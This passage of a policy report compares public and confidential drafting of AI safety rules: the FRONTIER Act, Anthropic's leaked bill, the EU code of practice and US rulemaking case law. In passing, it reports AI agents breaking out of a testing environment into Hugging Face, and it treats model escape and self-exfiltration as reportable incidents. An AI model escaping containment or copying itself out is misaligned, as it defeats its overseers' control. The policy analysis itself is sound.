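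The sponsors' July preemption clause is close to what Bullock had described. It covers state rules on the same three subjects he had named and leaves alone laws that protect minors and laws on how companies deploy AI, but it drops the three-year limit. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this would permanently restrict states, and that preemption would begin at once while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The official summary also leaves unclear whether the clause covers existing laws. It describes a bar on "new substantive obligations" but names three existing laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as targets.

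Trahan's office had indicated that it might fix the gap Bullock found in the whistleblower clause, but the July bill has no whistleblower protection, an omission ARI immediately criticized. The sponsors may have decided to leave the subject to Senator Chuck Grassley, whose separate bill Bullock considers the gold standard.

The change of office could also weaken the other provisions. The under secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules, covering safety frameworks, auditors and the definition of a modified model. The bill requires notice and comment, so in that time a new office with no authorized funding would have to hire staff, publish proposals and respond to comments. The June draft would have given the work to CAISI, which already exists, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

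Obernolte and Trahan reopened preemption, the most contested part of their deal, and dropped a whistleblower clause that they could apparently have fixed with a few lines. Supporters of early publication would have expected corrections mainly to parts of the draft outside that deal.

### Comments or events?

The cosponsors gave different explanations for the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Democrat Scott Peters said that researchers, experts and advocates had improved the draft and that "that process worked." The Republican Erin Houchin noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, evidently referring to OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Politicians launching a bill have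 reason to flatter the people who commented on it and to mention the news, so these remarks are weaker evidence than the timing of each change.

The narrower preemption clause is the best evidence that comments mattered. Critics had attacked the clause since the first day, the new scope closely matches a published suggestion, and no event in those seven weeks obviously required the change. But Trahan had wanted tight limits on preemption from the beginning, so the criticism may have helped her win an existing argument with Obernolte.

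Events probably did more to produce the emergency power. On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock complained that officials had improvised with authorities designed for other purposes, and that the company had received no due process. The July bill's provisions for written findings, expiry dates and hearings seem to be a response to that episode. The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though they could presumably still restrict one on other grounds.

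The idea of such a power predated the order against Fable 5. Anthropic had published a policy framework by June 10, and The Next Web reported its main request under the headline *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The order probably made an existing suggestion seem urgent.

The Hugging Face break-in became public only days before the sponsors introduced the bill, too late to explain a section with its own hearings, burden of proof and route of appeal, unless the sponsors heard about it well before everyone else. It could explain the shorter reporting deadline, since a number is easy to change late. But the June draft had taken much of its transparency section from California's SB 53, while New York's RAISE Act already required reports within 72 hours. Sponsors who wanted to displace New York's law had a good reason to match its deadline.

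A likely source of the weaker provisions is the sponsors' own negotiation, which stayed private before and after the draft. Neither comments nor events explain these provisions, and none of the critics above had asked for permanent preemption, an unfunded office or the end of whistleblower protection. Obernolte, who wanted preemption, may have accepted a narrower clause in return for making it permanent. If so, commenters had seven weeks to influence the bill but never saw the trade that removed the time limit on preemption.

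The revised bill had more support in Congress. Two members had released the draft, and six introduced the bill. It gained less support outside Congress. ARI said it was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns, but it still wanted changes. TechNet, an association of technology executives, had called the draft "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the bill without endorsing it.

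### The leaked bill

Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in outline. Both use the same thresholds as California law, about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and both preempt state laws on the same three subjects. They differ mainly in who can stop a model and who checks the evaluators, according to Hashim and to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

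| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| Who approves the evaluators? | The under secretary licenses them | They certify themselves and register with Commerce |
| Can Commerce set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| Can states suspend a model over catastrophic risk? | The summary doesn't address this directly | No |

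Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make its own case to the court, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than under existing law, and said it had made him "viscerally angry."

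Bullock objected to the draft's rules for evaluators. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and nobody would license them. He expected evaluators to compete by being lenient, as he had predicted that summer about Illinois's audit law. The drafters may have disagreed with him, but if they missed his earlier criticism, their confidential draft repeated a mistake already identified in public. Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic Hashim quotes, complained that the draft would displace state laws without creating a federal system that could change with the technology.

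Hashim also likes the draft's provisions on company security and its coverage of models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. He considers these improvements on the FRONTIER Act, but far too small to make up for the rest.

### Anthropic's reply

A spokesperson for Anthropic first defended the draft as nothing new, saying it set out the ideas in the Advanced AI Framework, a policy document the company had been promoting to lawmakers in Congress and the states since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That weekend, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the company had shared the result with a few of them.

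The framework was public, but it left out the operative wording, which was what the critics objected to. A reader who learned in June that Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models could not have guessed that a court would owe the government's judgment no deference. Cimino's own answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also weakens the defense that the framework was public. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption language "to better match the intentions" of the framework, so the draft had departed from it on preemption. In June, according to Quartz, the company had said that state rules should stay unless Congress matched or exceeded the rigor of its proposals.

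Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough." He wanted the next version to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful court test for blocking because officials might abuse the power, but agreed that the test must not be so hard to meet that nobody ever uses the power. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds.

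Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that a court can weigh costs and benefits for ordinary workplace hazards, but a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to giving it that power. Hashim quotes him as saying that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

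Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than Cimino on December 7. He acknowledged mistakes and said that his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

The episode supports the case for early publication in one respect. Within about three days of the leak, Anthropic promised to change its preemption clause. It had not changed the wording before then, whatever congressional offices had told it in private. If the draft had stayed confidential, one of those offices might have copied the clause into a bill.

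It is harder to say how much the secrecy itself hurt Anthropic. Critics treated the leak as revealing the company's motives, which they had not done with Obernolte and Trahan. But a company that drafts the rules for its own industry would arouse suspicion even if it published every page. The draft also appeared at a bad time, because by October people could compare it with the stricter FRONTIER Act, and a summer of AI incidents had raised expectations. Bullock had called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, even though it contained no power to stop a model. Anthropic's text might have had a milder reception if the company had published it in June.

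### The moratorium of 2025

An earlier attempt at preemption failed far more decisively. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced nearly all laws aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing." Obernolte supported it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a separate vote on it, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

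The moratorium was public for weeks before it failed. The House passed the package containing it in May, and the Senate voted on July 1. But its sponsors had not published it as a discussion draft or asked for comments. They had put it in a package that Republicans badly wanted to pass for other reasons. Legislators can miss a clause in a very long bill, at least for a while. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the package, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was there. Lobbyists did notice it, and *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against the package by May 30.

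Fewer senators disliked the idea than the lopsided vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The moratorium's content also explains the defeat at least as well as the way it reached the floor. States would have lost their laws for a decade and received no federal safety rules in return. In 2026, Obernolte and Trahan changed both the terms and the procedure by offering audits and transparency duties, cutting the period to three years and publishing a draft. Their bill has lasted longer than the moratorium did, but the House has not yet voted on it, and it is unclear which of the changes helped.

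### Where the bills stand

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The main frontier proposals are at very different stages.

| Proposal | How the public first saw it | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced bill, September 2025 | Introduced in the Senate |
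| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier part introduced separately |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Introduced bill, July 2026 | Introduced in the House |
| Senate bill (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Press report, September 2026 | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | Leak, October 2026 | Company has promised revisions |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer bill | Outline, November 2026 | Sponsors seeking comments |

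The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Returning members can reintroduce the same text, but it will need a new number, new committee action and, in some cases, new cosponsors.

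## Rules issued in successive public drafts: the EU code of practice and two comparisons

The European Union published three drafts of a code of practice on frontier AI safety before finishing it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives little detail on how to do so. The code supplies that detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act.

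Thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code was originally going to be written in private, but public and political pressure opened the process. It then ran much as advocates of staged disclosure recommend, starting with questions put out for consultation. The consultation closed in September 2024 and drew 427 submissions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting at the end of that month.

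The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on November 14. It was closer to an outline than a finished rule, with boxes of open questions under many provisions. One question was when outside testing of a model before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary." The Commission published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on December 19, with more detail and short notes on why the drafters had changed each part. It published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on March 11 and the final code on July 10, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act.

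Participants had two weeks to comment on the November draft, just under four weeks (over Christmas) on the December draft, and less than three on the March draft. They sent 354 responses to the November draft, and the experts published a new version three weeks after comments closed, which they admitted was too little time. They warned readers of the December draft that a provision might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet. No public draft appeared between March and July, so nobody outside the process could comment on the last round of changes.

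### Three provisions in four versions

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, with no stated exemptions | Required if the company can't show that its model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one, or no evaluator can be found |
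| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near misses, without undue delay | Serious incidents, with near misses encouraged | Serious incidents and some near-miss reporting | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, with near-miss data only where connected to one |

The November list of risks covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In December the experts moved the automation of AI research under loss of control, and in March they removed large-scale discrimination from the list.

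They had a legal reason. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. CDT, a digital rights group, rejected this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that general-purpose models will amplify existing risks because so many applications are built on them. CAIDP, an advocacy group that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the March draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act."

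These groups got part of what they wanted. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final code that covers the most advanced models, requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and privacy, when they look for further systemic risks. But a company can now conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, which the December draft did not allow.

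On the other side, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper filed in the German parliament's register, asked the experts to take manipulation off the list too. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques. The experts kept manipulation on the list. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the risks people usually have in mind when they talk about frontier safety, were on the list in all four versions.

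### Who tests the model

The notes in the December draft are unusually frank about the dispute over outside testing. Some participants wanted stricter requirements than those in the November draft, and others wanted testing to be voluntary. Model providers said that there were too few qualified assessors and that mandatory assessment could become a system of pre-release approval. The experts responded by requiring outside testing only where a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. They also let companies disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

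The March draft made outside assessment the normal requirement again. According to Slaughter and May, a law firm, technology industry bodies called the assessments "burdensome." The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves. LexisNexis (2025) described the draft as narrowing outside evaluation and reported a grace period until November 2025. Both descriptions may be fair, since a duty can apply to more models and still start later.

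The lobbying paper then proposed that the experts make the assessments optional. The code would encourage them only when a model posed additional risks and the company lacked expertise but could find a qualified assessor. The think tank interface, by contrast, wanted to require them for every model unless a four-week search had failed to find a qualified assessor.

The final text is much closer to interface's proposal. A company must use independent evaluators unless one of two exemptions applies. One covers a company that finds nobody suitable after an early and adequate search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

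The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code or have gone through the full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it or having its weights. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. A developer releasing its most capable model yet will therefore usually need outside evaluators, unless it cannot find any.

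The December draft was stricter in one respect. It also required outside assessment when a company lacked expertise, even if its model was similar to one already on the market, and the final text does not. But the final text gives much more detail about what evaluators need. For example, they should get the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator who gets a heavily restricted model for an afternoon can't find much, so these details may matter as much as the exemptions.

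The providers had more success on the timing of reports. The November draft required companies to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before making the decision it concerned, including a decision to release a model. The December draft required the report only by the time of release. According to the notes, this change came from providers' concern that an earlier report would look like a request for approval.

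### Incidents and near misses

The November draft required companies to report serious incidents but left the definition of one as an open question. The December draft used the definition that the Act applies to AI systems, but companies were to concentrate on deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. These are easier to identify than the Act's fourth kind of incident, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

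The final text includes all four and sets deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

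The company must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An official can check these deadlines by counting days, whereas enforcing "without undue delay" would mean arguing about what counts as undue. The company must also keep its records for five years, up from 12 months in the December draft.

The duty to report near misses fared worse. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not, such as a model finding a way out of its test environment and being stopped in time. The November draft required companies to report near misses. According to the December notes, one part of that draft had mentioned them and another had not, and the experts resolved the inconsistency by only encouraging companies to report them. The March draft apparently brought back some obligation, since the lobbying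 paper includes a request to remove it. In the final text, near-miss data belongs in a report only if it can reasonably be linked to a serious incident that did happen. The AI Office may therefore learn about a series of near misses only after someone has been hurt, when the information is less useful for prevention.

### What the three provisions leave out

The whistleblower provisions were weakened more. The December draft repeated the main requirements of EU whistleblower law at length. The March draft cut this to a commitment not to retaliate and to tell workers about any AI Office mailbox for reports. In the final text, non-retaliation is only one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture." EU law still protects whistleblowers whatever the code says, but in a statement published with the final chapter, the experts pointed to gaps in that law and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated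 reporting channel.

The experts also dropped the performance indicators that the December draft had attached to many commitments. Some were redundant, such as a target that a company describe its safeguards for 100% of risk tiers, which restated the duty to describe them. Others had some substance, such as one on giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in March that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft," though it approved of the changes to outside assessment. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* was more positive, praising the March draft for making companies' release decisions more transparent and setting clearer standards of evidence. These judgments are compatible because the experts were making some duties more precise while removing others.

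### The providers' workshops

In the spring of 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that model providers had privileged access to the drafters. They said providers had attended dedicated workshops with the experts, while civil society groups mostly had to rely on written comments and large online meetings.

The first provider workshop was on October 23, 2024, three weeks before the November draft, and all three drafts mention the workshops. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists the provider workshop among that draft's sources. So the companies spoke to the drafters at the stage when private access is most valuable, according to the research on US agencies.

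The European Commission argued in its defense that independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome wrote the code, and that everyone in the process could comment on it. In March 2025 it also announced additional workshops for civil society. It could have added that, under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics may "support the process."

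It is harder to show that the workshops changed the text. The December notes often record what "providers" wanted, and the drafters accommodated them on the timing of reports and, for a while, on outside assessment. But the notes don't distinguish what companies said in a workshop from what they wrote in the survey, where other participants could also make their case. On the three safety provisions, the drafters did not adopt the lobbying paper's requests to make outside assessment voluntary and to remove manipulation, and they adopted at most part of its request on near misses. However, this is only one paper, and companies may have won their most important points before November, when there was no text to compare.

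### Who signed, and how the code applies

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025. BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among those that committed to it, and Microsoft and Amazon also signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules.

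A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and find its own way of showing that it does. The drafts state that even following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance." The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

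Enforcement will depend on staff, and the experts urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring for technical specialists. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years. A code this demanding could become unworkable if it covers hundreds of models far behind the frontier.

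### Two comparisons from outside frontier safety

China's measures on generative AI mainly concern what public chatbots and image generators may produce, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier safety rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on April 11, 2023, took comments for about a month, and issued the final measures that July with six other government bodies.

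The final text, issued in July, was softer almost throughout. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data was truthful and accurate, which nobody training a model on large parts of the internet could do. The final text only required them to take effective measures to improve its quality. The regulators also removed a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, a requirement to verify users' identities, and a specific schedule of fines. They exempted organizations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. They kept the requirement that output uphold "core socialist values."

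Some of these changes corrected duties that were impossible to meet. Others were concessions to an industry the government wanted to grow. Several of the bodies that joined in issuing the final version are responsible for science, industry or economic planning. The regulators did not make the concessions to get companies to sign, since companies had little power to refuse the rules.

California's rules on automated decisions also don't deal with frontier AI safety. They cover businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. The California Privacy Protection Agency discussed a first draft in public in December 2023, revised it in 2024 and began the formal comment process that November. It published a narrower version in May 2025 and adopted the rules in July.

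The early drafts covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which could have included a spreadsheet that ranked job applicants. The adopted rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency also removed provisions on behavioral advertising and on using personal data to train AI. Businesses had complained about the cost, a member of the agency's board thought the drafts were too broad, and Governor Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 urging caution.

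The change made the definition clearer but took many businesses out of the rules. An employer can now avoid them if a person uses the software's advice but genuinely makes the decision. By the time of the change, the agency had been publishing drafts for well over a year, which gave opponents plenty of time to bring in the governor and legislators. The rules may therefore have lost some of their content because of the longer process, but the same opponents could have mobilized during the formal comment period, which the agency could not skip.

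### Whether weakening bought acceptance

The EU experts clarified the provisions closest to frontier safety more than they weakened them, and made most of their cuts elsewhere. Regulators in China and California mainly weakened their rules. One likely reason is that the EU legislature had already settled the basic duties. Companies would have to evaluate their models and report incidents even if they defeated the code, so they had some reason to help make it workable. California's privacy law told the agency to write rules on automated decisions but left their scope largely open, so opponents could still hope to limit what the rules covered.

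The signatures are weak evidence that concessions were necessary. Companies had good reason to sign without them, since the code gave them a predictable way to comply with a law that already bound them. The Ada Lovelace Institute also observed that the March draft drew largely on what companies were already doing or had promised to do, so signing required few changes. The concessions don't explain the refusals well either. Meta stayed out despite them, and xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the parts on transparency and copyright.

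Outside evaluation is the best test because, of the three duties, the industry fought it hardest. The experts relaxed it in December, made it the normal requirement again in March and kept it in July over the industry's objections. Most leading Western developers signed anyway. They might have refused to sign November's broader wording, which had no exemptions, but the duty did not have to be voluntary for them to sign. Removing discrimination from the list and demoting whistleblower protection probably gained the Commission less, since neither issue was Meta's or xAI's main complaint.

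## Whether an open process protects a rule in court and after enactment

A company that disliked the EU code could decline to sign it. A company that dislikes a US federal regulation can sue, and one that dislikes a statute can ask legislators to change it. Advocates of open drafting expect a rule to survive lawsuits and lobbying better if its drafters have already heard and answered the objections. Others worry that a public process gives opponents arguments and leaves them free to try again elsewhere.

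### Three court doctrines

Judges apply three doctrines to rules that US agencies issue after public comment.

The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the proposal adequately foreshadowed it. An agency that proposed a 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents could probably adopt a 10-day one, but not a licensing system. Pierce adds that the proposal must identify the data behind the rule. If an important new study appears before the agency finishes the rule, the agency may have to publish a supplementary notice. This could happen often with frontier AI because tests of new models appear all the time.

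The agency may reject a significant comment, but its answer has to deal with the point.

Some statutes let challengers raise in court only the objections that someone raised with the agency during the comment period. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires commenters to have raised the objection "with reasonable specificity." This is meant to stop companies from withholding their best argument until they are in court.

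### The unanswered comment in Ohio v. EPA

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows how much a rule's fate in court can depend on one public comment. The Clean Air Act requires states to limit pollution that drifts into their neighbors' air. In 2022 the EPA announced that it would reject more than 20 states' plans and proposed a single federal plan for 23 states. It chose pollution controls by finding the point where more spending in upwind states would improve downwind air very little.

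The EPA could impose its plan on a state only if it had validly rejected the state's own plan, and many commenters thought the rejections were legally flawed. They said that if courts agreed, states would drop out and the EPA would need "to conduct a new assessment" of which controls were worth the cost. The EPA responded with a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Courts then suspended one rejection after another, until the plan no longer covered 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the plan was supposed to address.

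Five justices halted enforcement against the challengers while the case continued. They thought the EPA would probably lose because it had never explained why controls chosen for 23 states would still be cost-effective for 11. The clause showed that the agency knew about the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation." The EPA published a fuller explanation after the oral argument, but the Court refused to consider it because the Act limits judges to the reasons an agency gave when it issued the rule.

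Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the EPA's method probably did not depend on the number of states. *Supreme Court blocks EPA’s ‘Good Neighbor’ air pollution rule* (Howe, 2024) quotes her calling the mistake an "alleged procedural error that likely had no impact on the plan." She also doubted that the comments had raised the objection. The majority answered that raising it in substance was enough, so the requirement that objections be specific gave the EPA little protection.

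The challengers had helped create the situation that the comments described. According to E&E News' *Supreme Court blocks EPA smog control plan*, industries and Republican-led states first sued over the rejected state plans, then used their success to attack the federal plan. They did not have to prove that the federal plan was bad. The ruling was a temporary halt, not a final judgment, and the Court said that the EPA did not have to address every possible combination of states. But other agencies have lost on similar grounds. Cooley PubCo (2024) compares the case with one in which a court struck down an SEC rule on stock buybacks, partly because the SEC failed to respond to comments.

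### How one record serves both sides

A good comment record protects an agency in court. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, so an objection that the agency has answered sensibly usually fails. Where the specificity requirement applies, an objection that nobody raised during the comment period usually fails too.

But lawyers also write comments with the agency's duty to answer them in mind. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* tells clients that the case "proves the value of challenging an agency's factual assumptions" during the comment period. Some rough arithmetic shows why volume helps challengers. If an agency has a 99.5% chance of answering any one point adequately, it has a 78% chance of answering 50 points without a lapse, but only an 8% chance with 500. (The 99.5% is invented, and real lapses are neither independent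 nor always fatal.)

A rule on frontier AI audits could fail as the smog plan did. Suppose an agency sets its audit schedule assuming that twenty licensed auditors will be available, and a developer comments that there will be only four. The agency could defend the schedule with evidence that more auditors will enter the market or that four could do the work. If it only added a clause applying the schedule regardless of the number of auditors, it would acknowledge the objection but not answer it.

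The doctrines also favor some challengers over others. Pierce points out that a regulated company can always sue to challenge a rule that costs it money, while courts often hold that people who would benefit from a rule have no right to sue when an agency decides not to issue it. An agency that fears a lawsuit therefore has more reason to satisfy the company.

Pierce wants less of this procedure. In The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, he gives two examples of agencies acting quickly and well without comment periods. A federal steamboat commission that faced neither mandatory procedures nor judicial review issued rules between 1852 and 1855 that cut boiler explosions by more than 80%. The other example is the rescue of the financial system in 2008. But he chose two successes, and a commission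 with the same freedom could have issued bad rules just as quickly.

None of the three doctrines applies to a statute. A public drafting process may help sponsors notice a conflict with the Constitution or federal law, but it gives the finished statute no legal protection. So the legal argument for openness applies to the rules a new AI office would write under the FRONTIER Act, and hardly at all to the Act itself.

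### Bringing opponents to the table

Opponents might be less likely to sue over a rule they helped write. US agencies have tried this through negotiated rulemaking, in which companies, advocacy groups and the agency meet as a committee, normally in public, and try to agree on a proposal. The agency then publishes the agreed text for comment in the usual way. Supporters said this saved time and prevented lawsuits.

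Coglianese checked both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Agencies had finished 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, less than 0.1% of all final rules. He compared the 12 from the EPA with ordinary EPA rules.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Ordinary comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 2.8 years | 3.0 years for substantial EPA rules |
| Share that opponents challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all EPA rules, 35% of significant rules on air and hazardous waste |

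An earlier study had found that negotiation saved eleven months, but it covered only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. Coglianese also found that speeches by William Ruckelshaus, the administrator who had promised to run the EPA openly, were the source of the common belief that opponents challenged 80% of the agency's rules in court, and that the figure was not based on any analysis.

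Some of the lawsuits came from groups that had not been on the committee. The EPA's committee on cleaner gasoline included oil companies, carmakers and environmentalists but nobody from the trucking companies that carry fuel, and their trade association sued over a clause that made them liable for the fuel's quality. Another committee agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern" in a rule on furniture coatings, and three chemical trade associations that had not taken part sued over the label. Other lawsuits came from committee members. An asbestos industry group signed its committee's limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then sued anyway.

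Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rulemaking, called these findings "meaningless." He argued that Coglianese's use of official notices made negotiations look slow, because some agencies had published a proposal long before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had started counting only when an agency announced that it would negotiate. Harter was right that one rule was delayed while Congress amended the Clean Air Act, but ordinary rules face such delays too. Four years later, Coglianese (2001) answered Harter again in the 62-page *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*.

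Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate were 35%, as it was for comparable rules, six or more of the 12 would still end up in court about one time in five. The result is stronger evidence against the 20% rate that a White House review had claimed for negotiated rules, because at that rate the chance would be only about one in fifty. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how much damage they did. The court upheld the asbestos rule completely, and the EPA settled several of the other cases by revising particular clauses.

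Negotiation may have other benefits. Freeman and Langbein concluded from a study of EPA rules that it generated more information and trust than the ordinary process, and made rules more acceptable to the people who had helped develop them. That last benefit doesn't extend to the fuel haulers. Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation can even widen the range of conflict, as it did with the furniture rule, where the committee created the disputed list to reach agreement. A committee on frontier AI might seat the largest developers, a few safety groups and some academics, and a cloud provider or a startup that builds on other companies' models might then sue over the rule.

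### Comments and Supreme Court votes

Judge-Lord (2016), in *Why Do Courts Defer to Administrative Agency Judgment?*, tested whether agencies win more often at the Supreme Court when more people have taken part in making a policy. He found that justices were less likely to vote for the agency when its policy had gone through notice and comment than in similar cases about policies made in other ways. This contradicts what justices and legal scholars often say, which is that courts give extra weight to policies that have gone through notice and comment.

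Among the rules that had gone through notice and comment, however, those with more comments received more votes from justices. Whether most of the comments supported the agency made no detectable difference. Judge-Lord suggests that justices may not know which side most comments took, because agencies usually report the number of comments prominently in final rules and write less about the positions. Agencies may also take more care over a rule that many people are watching, in which case that care, rather than the comments, would explain the extra votes. But Judge-Lord also describes the Administrative Procedure Act as a source of "procedural liabilities", because more required steps give challengers more mistakes to find.

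The result is tentative because it rests on 134 individual votes, equal to about 15 cases with all nine justices voting, and the Supreme Court hears only a tiny and unusual share of disputes. The rules also date from years when courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in June 2024.

Judge-Lord also found that agencies did worse in court when challengers accused them of going too far than when they were accused of doing too little. This finding may matter more for AI, because developers challenging a frontier AI rule would usually argue that the agency had gone too far. Having collected many public comments would not help an agency that had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

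### Which laws get amended

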